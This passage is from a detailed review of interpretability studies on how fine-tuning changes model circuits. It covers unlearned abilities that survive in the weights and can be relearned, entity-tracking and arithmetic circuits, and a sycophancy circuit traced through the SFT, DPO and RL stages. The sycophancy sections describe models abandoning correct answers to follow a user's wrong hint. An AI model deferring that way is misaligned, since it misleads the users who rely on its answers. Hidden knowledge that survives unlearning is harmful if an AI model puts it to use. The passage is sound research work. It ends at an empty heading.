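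A prompt that does not contain a fact cannot teach it, so if the model produces the fact, the fact was in the weights. Cancelling a direction also adds little information. But more training on the old task may teach the ability again, so recovery after such training does not by itself show that the ability survived. In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid this problem. They gave an attacker some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, let the attacker fine-tune the model on them, and then tested the model on *other* facts that unlearning should have removed and that nobody could infer from the first set. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its original level. The attacker's training cannot have taught them, so the weights must still have held most of them.

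Restoring neurons to their earlier state falls somewhere in between, because the restored neurons might have stored the missing fact. In the first of the two Anthropic posts, researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model forget a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen restored neurons is not far below that range, so they could plausibly store a fact. If the same few dozen neurons bring back answers to many unrelated questions, they are much more likely to control access to the answers than to store them, but if each answer needs its own few dozen, the evidence that the answers were only hidden is weaker.

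The speed at which a model relearns an ability gives information about its internal structure that its outputs don't show. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* demonstrates this most clearly. It compares two students trained to imitate an "oracle" model that lacked an ability. One started from the weights of a model that had the ability, the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle's outputs, but the first relearned the ability quickly, while the second was as slow as the oracle. Training the first student to match those outputs had evidently not removed the structure that supported the ability.

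But a model can keep structure that helps with relearning without keeping the whole mechanism intact. Suppose recalling a fact takes six steps, and unlearning destroys one of them. A little training could rebuild that step or bypass it through previously idle heads, as happens after ablation. The ability would return quickly in either case, so fast recovery under reverse fine-tuning doesn't show that the mechanism was intact. To establish that, an investigator would have to check whether the retrained model uses the same components as the original, or read the intermediate results out of the suppressed model before any retraining. Jain and colleagues did the latter with probes, which is one reason their evidence is stronger than relearning times alone.

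A failed attempt to revive an ability would be no easier to interpret. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a test of whether unlearning hides knowledge of biology behind a general tendency to refuse. The test removes the refusal mechanism and compares accuracy on biology questions with accuracy under random controls. If the knowledge did not return, that would show only that the refusal mechanism wasn't what was hiding it. The knowledge could still be hidden in some other way.

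An ability can survive fine-tuning even if its mechanism changes, so even a complete revival wouldn't show that the mechanism had stayed the same. After DPO, GPT-2 still had every toxic value vector and could return to its old level of toxicity. But on the same prompts, thousands of small changes had altered the residual stream from which it predicted the next word, and it used the toxic neurons less. Its mechanism therefore differed from the base model's, if only slightly.

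How much of the old ability survives may depend on which parts of the model training targets. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that unlearning was more robust to relearning and changed question formats when it targeted the components involved in recalling facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a later version of this work, adds that the method of choosing the components greatly affects robustness. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that methods applied after pretraining are unlikely to remove an ability both robustly and efficiently, unless they damage the model enough to destroy the relevant structure. These findings are compatible, since a targeted method can be more robust than an untargeted one and still leave a model that relearns the ability much faster than a model that never had it.

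## Entity tracking and arithmetic: the same circuit, stronger or rewired

When fine-tuning suppresses an ability, much of the mechanism behind it tends to survive. Three studies examined the opposite case, mapping a circuit before and after supervised fine-tuning made a model better at a task. In two of them, one on tracking objects in boxes and one on choosing the right name or year, the researchers concluded that the old circuit stays and gets stronger. In the third, on arithmetic, they found that the heads mostly stay but the connections between them change markedly.

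### Which object is in which box

Prakash and colleagues gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, with entries like "The apple is in Box F", followed by the words "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Because the list names each object before its box, a model can't succeed just by finding "Box F contains the" earlier in the prompt. Guessing among the seven objects would be right about 14% of the time.

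The base model, Meta's open Llama-7B, got 66% of the entity-tracking questions right. Of the three fine-tuned versions tested, Vicuna, trained on user conversations, scored 67%. Goat, trained on arithmetic with LoRA, scored 82%, as did FLoat, trained on the same data without LoRA. None of this training was about boxes, so the gain from arithmetic is rather surprising.

To find the circuit in Llama, the researchers used path patching. They paired each prompt with a noise version that had a different question, different box labels and different objects. They then ran the model on the original prompt, but replaced the signal along one path (for example, from one head straight to the output) with the signal from the noise version. The path's score is

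$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the right object in the normal run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ its probability after the replacement. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The researchers collected the heads with the most negative scores, looked for the heads that fed those, and kept working backwards. This gave them 90 heads. They dropped the ones that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. They searched only among attention heads and kept every feed-forward layer running.

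The 72 heads work in sequence. A few heads at the first mention of the box's label gather information about that entry in the list. Heads at the second mention, in the question, pick up the entry's position, and position transmitter heads carry it to the last token. There, 40 value fetcher heads use the position to attend to the right object and copy that object to the output.

The evidence that these heads carry a position comes from patching their outputs from one prompt into another. Suppose the question in one prompt is about its third box, and the question in another, with different boxes and objects, is about its first. If a head's output encodes "third", then patching it from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the third object in the second prompt. An automatic search found that five of the seven transmitter heads carried position in this sense.

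Prakash and colleagues then ran this circuit in the fine-tuned models, setting every head outside the circuit to its average output. They also repeated the search in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each.

| Model | Full model | Llama's 72-head circuit | Goat's 175-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 81% |
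| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the 72 heads still matter after fine-tuning. In Goat they recover 89% of the full model's accuracy (73 out of 82 points). But Llama already had most of that accuracy, so the 89% overstates how much of the improvement comes from the original circuit. Goat gained 16 points over Llama, and the original heads on their own account for only 7 of them.

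The larger circuits contain 54 of the original 72 heads, and the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components into the circuit. But the table suggests that many of them were already useful, because Goat's circuit reaches 77% in the untouched Llama, well above the 66% of Llama's own. The researchers suspect that this is because Goat's circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Llama's 72-head circuit leaves out nearly all of the same heads, though, and does worse, so the extra heads are probably contributing something. The difference in size also reflects how many heads the researchers chose to start with, 90 for Llama and 200 for Goat, since path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff.

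### Moving activations from the fine-tuned model to the base model

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They took the outputs of one group of heads from Goat's run on a prompt, put them into Llama's run on the same prompt, and measured how often Llama now named the right object. They did this for each group in the chain, and again with FLoat in place of Goat.

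Patching either of two groups raised Llama's accuracy. Patching the value fetchers raised it to the fine-tuned level, and patching the position transmitters gave a substantial part of that gain. Llama and the fine-tuned model therefore still encoded this information in compatible ways.

The value fetchers are the last heads in the chain, so their outputs include the benefit of everything Goat did better earlier on. The value fetcher result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved these heads themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching activations between models locates where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where training changed the weights. The patched heads also came from Goat's larger circuit, so the experiment doesn't separate old heads that got stronger from heads found only in the second search.

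The transmitter result is better evidence for strengthening. That patch gives Llama only a better signal about where to look, and Llama's own value fetchers still have to retrieve the answer. They could, so the base model was already able to use more precise position information than it was getting.

A later study, *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), moved a fine-tuned model's stored processing of the prompt into its base model. This was enough to transfer the conventions and dispositions it examined, but the capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. The box results fit this loosely, since the two groups that helped Llama both act at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

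### Amplified, damaged and restored heads in GPT-2

Arithmetic training improved box tracking as a side effect, whereas Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained a model directly on the task whose circuit they were studying. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences of the Mary-and-John type for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and mapped the circuit again at several points. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference was about 3.55 before training.

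| Epochs | Full model | Circuit found at that point | Part due to new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The last column compares the new circuit with the original circuit, both run in the same fine-tuned model. New heads supply about a fifth of the circuit's margin after 3 epochs and under 2% after 100, even though the circuit keeps growing. Nearly all of the long-run increase therefore comes from heads that were already in the original circuit.

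Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and find three sources of it. First, existing heads perform the same functions more strongly. For example, one name mover head attends much less to the repeated name and writes the right one more strongly. Second, new heads begin to perform functions that the circuit already contained. Third, some backup heads, which used to copy the name only when the main heads were missing, become regular name movers. The direct effect of one of these rises from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The heads that suppress the right name also get stronger.

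They also inserted only the *attention patterns* of the fine-tuned heads into the original model, one head at a time, and the margin rose for heads in the original circuit. This is good evidence that the rest of the original model could already use the sharper attention. But strengthening was a likely outcome on this task, because GPT-2 small got about 98% of these sentences right before training and had little left to learn except to prefer the right name by a wider margin.

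The researchers then tried to break the circuit by training on corrupted data. In one dataset, they replaced the final name with a random one not mentioned earlier in the sentence, so that Mark gives flowers to Stephanie, for example. After 3 epochs, the model still slightly preferred "Mary" (a logit of 21.70) to "Elizabeth" (21.40) in a sentence about Mary and John. The name movers had stopped copying. According to Chhabra and colleagues, this happened because the heads that normally direct attention away from the repeated name now directed it away from both names.

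Another dataset ended with the repeated name, so that Mark gives flowers to Mark. After 5 epochs, the margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the heads that used to suppress the right name suppressed the repeated one instead. A third dataset, which changed the name in the middle of the sentence, had no noticeable effect.

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the damage is localized, because inserting attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original had the most effect at heads in the known circuit. The test is somewhat circular, because it measures performance only on the Mary-and-John task. It is therefore bound to pick out heads that matter for that task, and it would miss damage to anything else. It did find some heads that had newly joined the circuit, including one that had become a name mover for the repeated name.

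Retraining the corrupted models on the clean sentences for a few epochs restored the ability, in a circuit much like the original. The circuits found after retraining recovered 95% and 96% of the full models' performance. The heads themselves had changed what they did and then changed back, unlike in the wrapper that Jain and colleagues described, where the old mechanism keeps running underneath. The experiment has no comparison with a model learning the task for the first time, so we can't tell how much the old structure helped.

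The same pattern appeared in a task about years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 41. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. After 3 epochs of training, the full model scored 95% and the circuit alone scored 84%, about the same as the full GPT-2 small before training. Training on examples with the end year before the start year lowered the full model's score to −97%. Retraining on correct data brought it back up to 94%, and the circuit alone then scored 88%.

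In this case, corruption removed most of the attention heads from the circuit, and the feed-forward layers switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones. Chhabra and colleagues also count this as localized damage, because no new heads were added to the circuit. But a measure of overlap between the circuit's heads before and after corruption would have shown a drastic change.

### Arithmetic and the count of connections

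Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, deliberately chose tasks that the base model did badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and the values of linear functions. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 97.4% on addition and subtraction within 100, from 9.9% to 69.7% on the same operations within 500, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on sequences.

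They looked for circuits in terms of edges. An edge links one component's output to the input of a later component. The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus. It then estimates how much the loss would change if one edge carried its corrupted signal:

$$\text{score}(E) = \left|\,(\mathbf{e}_{\text{corr}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_k} L \,\right|.$$

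The bracket is the difference between the corrupted and the clean signal on the edge. The sum averages the gradient of the loss over $m = 5$ points between them. An edge scores highly if its signal differs a lot between the two prompts and the loss is sensitive to that difference. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges. In the usual form of this method, a node (a head or a feed-forward layer) belongs to the circuit if at least one of those edges connects to it.

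They repeated this at successive checkpoints during training. If the initial circuit had $N$ edges, and $c_t$ edges entered or left it in step $t$ of $n$, the average rate of change is

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N} \times 100\%.$$

This rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under two other parameter-efficient methods, under full fine-tuning, and in two larger models. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and fewer edges changed between checkpoints as accuracy levelled off. The researchers then used these changes to decide which layers should get more LoRA capacity.

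This rate measures turnover, which can be much larger than the net change. For example, a circuit might start with 1,000 edges, while 50 others near the cut-off repeatedly enter at one checkpoint and leave at the next. The rate is 5%, but after an even number of steps the circuit is the same as at the start.

### Whether the studies really disagree

Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier work mainly to task difficulty. They argue that earlier researchers found little more than a few added heads because they used tasks the base model already did well, or trained on general data. But the measures also differed. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted edges, while Prakash and colleagues counted heads, and the two studies' results for heads roughly agree.

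The effect of counting heads rather than edges is easier to check. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) counted both in the same three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The prompts made false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models went along with the claim in 65–87% of cases and the tuned models in 22–37%. The overlap (Jaccard index) between base and tuned models was 0.60–0.82 for the important heads and 0.39–0.61 for the important edges. In every pair, the edges appeared to have changed more than the heads.

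The heads helped cause the behaviour. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the base models' acceptance of false statements by 31 to 83 percentage points, while removing random late-layer heads made almost no difference.

So counting edges does make the same training look more disruptive than counting nodes does, partly because a head can stay in the circuit while its edges change. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and 10 of them are replaced by others, half its edges have changed, but the head still counts as unchanged. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if only noise moved them across the cut-off for inclusion.

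Measurements of circuit overlap are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeatedly extracted circuits from unchanged models, resampling the prompts each time, and found an average overlap of only 0.561. It tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The search method also matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the circuits that two methods produced for one task, in a Pythia model of the size that Wang, Hu and colleagues used, and found an overlap of just 0.281. These figures come from other tasks and circuit sizes, so they give only a rough baseline, but two of the three edge overlaps in *Rewired or Gated?* are close to 0.561 or above it.

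*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using the top 5% of edges as in the arithmetic study. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64–66% of these edges. Within a single model, the circuits for prompts with low and high anchor numbers shared 66–71%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

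A more basic problem is that fine-tuning cannot add or remove edges in these studies. Every component can read what all earlier ones have written to the residual stream, so only the edges' scores change. If fine-tuning doubles the output of a few heads, their edges will tend to rise in the ranking and push others out of the top 5%, even if every head still reads from the same sources and performs the same function. The kind of strengthening that Chhabra and colleagues observed would therefore also produce edge turnover. To show rewiring, Wang, Hu and colleagues would have needed to show that some head had come to depend on a new source, or that the base model's edges no longer sufficed in the fine-tuned model. Prakash and colleagues ran the second test on heads.

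Comparing circuits by their shared heads can mislead when the circuits differ in size. Llama's circuit has 72 heads and Goat's has 175, with 54 in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.28. *Rewired or Gated?* treats anything below 0.3 as rewiring, so its rule would classify the best-known case of an unchanged mechanism as rewired. The rule would be unfair here, because circuits of these sizes could not score above 0.41 even if one contained the other. Whether circuits grow after fine-tuning may also depend on how researchers extract them. Prakash's circuits grew, while *Circuit Condensation* found that ordinary fine-tuning shrank them.

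Difficulty only partly explains the difference. It fits GPT-2 small, which had almost nothing left to learn about Mary and John, but it fits Llama less well. Prakash and colleagues write in a slide that "Base LM is not great at entity tracking," and Llama's 66% is not so far above the 46.9% that Pythia got on sums within 100. A clearer difference between the studies is that Pythia was fine-tuned on the same task it was tested on, whereas Goat was fine-tuned on a different one.

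The arithmetic study could provide a better test, because its addition and subtraction tasks differ mainly in the size of the numbers, and base accuracy on them ranges from 46.9% to 9.9%. If difficulty drives rewiring, more edges should change as the numbers get larger. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe the edges as becoming more concentrated along this series, but they don't mention more of them changing. Comparing circuits is also a problem when the base model fails the task. A circuit that faithfully reproduces a model with 9.9% accuracy mostly produces wrong answers, and it would be odd if a model that had learned to add still used it unchanged.

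Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoided this by analysing only prompts that both models answered correctly. They studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, each before and after further training turned it into a diffusion model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In each table cell, the figure for the Qwen pair comes first.

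| Task | Base accuracy | Edge overlap | Component overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 95.6%, 97.2% | 0.193, 0.088 | 0.105, 0.124 |
| Choosing a later year | 96.2%, 94.3% | 0.290, 0.054 | 0.515, 0.117 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 63.2%, 64.0% | 0.225, 0.018 | 0.429, 0.124 |
| Reaching a target number | 23.6%, 25.3% | 0.008, 0.032 | 0.093, 0.081 |

The hardest task has very low edge overlap in both pairs, as the difficulty explanation predicts. But in the Qwen pair, filling a gap preserved more edges than choosing a name, even though the base model was far worse at filling gaps. Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a task requires looking ahead. The two harder tasks both require it, so difficulty and task structure vary together. The training objective also changed, which makes this a more drastic intervention than ordinary fine-tuning.

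The component column is also evidence against a general rule that heads persist while connections change. On the name-choosing task, the Qwen pair kept a smaller share of its top components than of its top edges.

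## Following a user's wrong hint: one circuit traced through each training stage

The entity-tracking and arithmetic studies compared a model before and after fine-tuning. This can show that a head's output has changed, but the change may come from the head's own weights or from the input it receives from earlier layers. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) separate these causes by moving weights and attention patterns between checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. They study a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user adds "I think the answer is B."

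The study relies mainly on two model families, Tulu-3 (built on Llama-3.1-8B) and OLMo-2, which have public checkpoints for every stage. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then an RL stage that rewards answers a program can check. The study also uses pairs of base and aligned (post-trained) models from four other families.

### The task and the heads

Each multiple-choice question comes in two versions, one plain and one with a cue. A cue is text that points to a wrong option X without giving real evidence for it. It may be the user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about X, or an example showing the same question with the wrong answer.

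Caving is the share of questions on which the model switches to X, out of those it answers correctly without the cue. Aligned models caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. Susceptibility also counts shifts too small to change the answer:

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cued prompt}) - p(X \mid \text{plain prompt}).$$

If a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer it suggests from 10% to 40%, and the right answer still has 55%, susceptibility is 0.30 even though the right answer remains the most likely one.

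To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues reset one head at a time to its output on the plain prompt and counted how many answers switched back. They then took the eight heads that switched the most answers back and reset them together on other questions. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, they left one type of cue out when selecting heads, and resetting the selected heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused. In Qwen-2.5-14B, resetting eight heads reversed only 44% of the switches.

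The paper calls a head a reader if the token it attends to most is usually the letter of the cued option. A writer usually attends most to other tokens, but resetting it reverses many switches. The evidence that readers pick up the letter and writers pass it on is thin. In Gemma-2-2b, the only model where the researchers tested this, resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers were held at their cued outputs. But resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and 3 with the writers held, so the writers also pass on signals from heads that are not readers. A reader may also attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it, since the letters appear in the list of options too.

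*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides independent evidence for the writers. Its main "decision heads" include the strongest heads that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama and OLMo. Giving these heads the attention patterns from a prompt without the persuasive text, while leaving everything else about them unchanged, removed much of the persuasion. The cue seems to work mainly by changing which tokens the heads attend to.

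### Copying the base model's weights

If post-training had built caving into these heads, restoring their base-model weights in an aligned model should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied over the query and output weights of three reader heads and three writer heads. The SFT version of Tulu-3 then chose the cued option on 81–82% of the test prompts, up from 80%. In the aligned Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to 95–99%. Copying one whole attention layer had no larger effect, and neither did copying the heads' key and value weights in Tulu.

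Copying a head's weights changes only how the head processes its inputs, whereas activation patching also carries over the effects of earlier layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) uses the same distinction to locate facts learned in fine-tuning, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) blends the weights of two checkpoints to find which differences account for a change in behaviour.

A null result could also mean that copying weights never has much effect in this setup. As a positive control, the researchers copied weights from the SFT model into the base model. Copying only the feed-forward weights of the first two layers raised the share of cued answers from 21% to 57%, and copying all the weights of the first twelve layers raised it to 90%, above the SFT model's own 80%. The reader and writer heads are in layers 15 to 20, so they still had their base weights. Apparently, these heads could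 already produce cued answers in the base model if they received the right input from earlier layers.

A before-and-after comparison would probably have missed this. It would have shown that the heads' outputs had changed and that patching those outputs changed the answer, which is easy to mistake for a change in the heads themselves. The copies do not rule out that post-training changed the heads. Gupta and colleagues claim only that it did not build the circuit they identified.

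Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for heads that carry a user's stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Seven of the top ten heads were the same in both models. The tuned model's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, more than double the 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed. The effects were measured by patching the heads' outputs, so the increase could come from changes in the heads or in their inputs. It could also come partly from the prompts, because the base model received plain text and the tuned model received a chat template.

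### How chat format misleads

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Aligned models have learned to use these marks, but a base model may not be able to. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when given a chat-formatted prompt. Testing both models on the same chat-formatted prompts therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage.

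Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models in both formats. The table gives caving rates on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned | Chat, base | Chat, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
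| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 21% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training seems to make the two Gemma models and Llama start caving to a user's wrong hint, and to make OLMo-2 cave much more. In plain text, the base models already cave often, and only OLMo-2 caves more after post-training. That increase is not statistically significant when the researchers score written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

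The same lead author had reached the opposite conclusion three months earlier. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and aligned models identical prompts. They counted 11 switches in the Llama base model and about 5,950 in the aligned one, and concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes the weakness. The October paper gives chat format as one reason such comparisons can mislead.

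The paper attributes this to base models rarely answering correctly in chat format, which leaves them few correct answers to abandon. This explanation is incomplete, because the rates in the table already exclude questions the base model got wrong. On 40 questions that the Llama base model could answer in chat format, it never followed the wrong hint, while the aligned model did so on nearly half. The unfamiliar format seems to reduce both the base model's accuracy and its response to the hint.

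In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) started the assistant's turn with "Answer:" to make the task easier for base models. With this help, all four base models deferred to a claim in the prompt, and the template neither created nor removed that deference. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the deference appeared in OLMo-2 within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

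Yao and colleagues also give a reason to interpret the lower caving rates in plain text cautiously. A model switches to the user's answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds by more than the lead its own answer had over that one. Post-training made the typical lead over the runner-up about two to twenty times larger, so a tuned model can cave less while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

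### Two hundred ordinary examples

The heads appear to work already in plain text, so Gupta and colleagues tested what makes them work in chat. They fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA for only 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the resulting models chose the cued option on 86–94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the full Tulu-3 SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found earlier in Meta's own aligned version of Llama reversed 54–73% of the new switches, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code raised the rate of choosing the cued option to 81–91%.

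These percentages count every cued prompt, including questions that the model could not answer even without the cue, and the briefly tuned models answered fewer questions correctly without it (48–54%, against 73% for the SFT model). But the result doesn't depend on that way of counting. On a separate set of questions, chosen without regard to any model's answers, susceptibility after 200 examples matched the SFT model's 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the untuned base model.

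Two further experiments changed no weights. In the first, the researchers put eight generic dialogue turns before the question, which raised the base model's rate of cued answers from 22% to 69%. Chat roles seem to matter, because on 41 prompts that the model answered correctly either way, the dialogue caused 19 switches, while the same text without speaker roles caused none. However, these prompts came from only 11 distinct questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

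In the second experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' residual streams at layer 12 on prompts without cues, then added that average to the base model's stream at the last token. The rate of cued answers rose from 18% to 87%, while a random vector of similar size had no effect. The later heads kept their base weights, so only their input had changed. This agrees with the result from the hybrid that took its early layers from the SFT model.

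Cue-following can therefore be a side effect of learning to act as an assistant. Preference training may also produce sycophancy as a side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3 becomes sycophantic at the DPO stage although its preference data look neutral. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a probe had only a weak effect. *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found no signal for sycophancy in these data. Neither result shows which heads changed.

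### The rise from DPO to the final RL stage

Gupta and colleagues next compared each DPO checkpoint with the RL checkpoint trained from it. They made 13 comparisons, using five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and up to four question sets per model. Susceptibility rose in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the increases were modest, between 0.01 and 0.08, and the largest was 0.116, on arithmetic in OLMo-2-7B. Confidence on the plain questions didn't fall reliably, so a general loss of confidence doesn't explain the increases.

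The rewards at this stage come from automatic checks, so the usual explanation for sycophancy, that human raters reward agreement, doesn't easily explain this increase. The paper doesn't establish the cause.

The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where susceptibility changed by −0.001. This is weak evidence about RL in large models, because RL barely altered this one. Relative to the size of the weights, the 70B update was 45 times smaller than the 8B update, so a large increase in susceptibility was very unlikely.

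### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

On a set of graded suggestions, the readers in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B attended to the cued letter more often after RL. This change could explain the rise in susceptibility. To test this kind of explanation, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between the DPO and RL checkpoints in the six layers just below the first reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo).

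They first ran one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt and recorded how much attention every head in those six layers paid to every earlier token. Then they ran the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt, but replaced its attention patterns in those layers with the donor's. The recipient still used its own weights to compute what information to copy from the attended tokens, and its other layers ran as usual. Finally, they measured the recipient's susceptibility and calculated how far it had moved towards the donor's:

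$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

$S_{\text{recipient}}$ and $S_{\text{donor}}$ are the two checkpoints' normal susceptibilities. If $M$ is 0, the swap did not change the recipient's susceptibility, and if it is 1, the recipient reached the donor's level. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the RL checkpoint 0.36. If swapping in the RL checkpoint's patterns raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.34, $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67.

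For suggested answers, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. The RL patterns made the DPO checkpoint more susceptible, and the DPO patterns made the RL checkpoint less susceptible. Answers to the plain questions stayed correct. The estimates are rough because they come from 57 and 54 questions and involve dividing by a small difference, but all their confidence intervals exclude zero.

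The readers do not explain the difference in susceptibility well, at least in Tulu. Scaling their attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's level moved susceptibility no closer to that checkpoint's. In OLMo, the same change gave an $M$ of only 0.36 to 0.37. Higher reader attention after RL therefore mostly reflects a change elsewhere, as in the worked example of a head whose score rises without improving the answer.

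The swap doesn't show which weights RL changed. A head's attention pattern depends on both its query and key weights and the residual stream that reaches it, so the original change could be in the six layers or below them. Exchanging only the query vectors gave an $M$ of 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu, but a change in the query vectors could also come from either place. Copying weights between the DPO and RL checkpoints could have distinguished the two possibilities, but Gupta and colleagues did not do this.

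### Controls and rules that failed

Replacing attention patterns in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. The researchers had therefore required in advance that the chosen layers move susceptibility more than twice as far as any control set that avoided both them and the reader layers. The Tulu result did not meet this requirement. Two random sets that included layer 17, which holds the main writer, gave an $M$ of 0.63 to 0.74.

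The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, this time also avoiding the writer's layer. In all 80 results (two models, two directions, 20 sets), $M$ stayed between −0.3 and 0.3. Layer 17 on its own gave 0.68 and 0.64, and together with the six chosen layers it gave 0.88 and 0.89. These shares overlap, as one would expect if the writer's attention in the donor already reflects what the donor's earlier layers did. The failure weakens the claim that the six layers are special, but it also locates the effect where one would expect it from the circuit. The researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results, and they later tested that layer on the same questions.

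In all, 13 of the rules set in advance were not met, and the table shows seven more of them. Attention scaling means multiplying the attention to the cue by a constant.

| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling in all layers until reader attention matches | $M$ at least 0.6 in all four runs | 0.51 in one Tulu run |
| Scaling at the readers only | $M$ at least 0.6 | 0.36–0.37 in OLMo, about zero in Tulu |
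| Exchanging only value vectors | $M$ below 0.3 | 0.33–0.38 in Tulu |
| Adding one fixed shift to the queries | $M$ at least 0.3 | 0.23–0.24 in OLMo |
| Swap with new types of cue, first run | Random controls below 0.3 | One Tulu control at 0.47 |
| Reader attention after RL, four main cue types | Significant rise in both models | Not significant in Tulu |
| Scaling the six layers in base models | Susceptibility rises at every step | Small dip at the last step in OLMo |

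Most of these failures concern where the change acts. The result for value vectors shows that in Tulu the copied information changed as well as the attention. With the new types of cue, the six-layer swap still gave an $M$ of 0.48 to 0.78 in the three cases where the two checkpoints differed measurably. The researchers kept their rules in a log without external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates, though the number of failures suggests the rules weren't written afterwards.

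### Outside multiple choice

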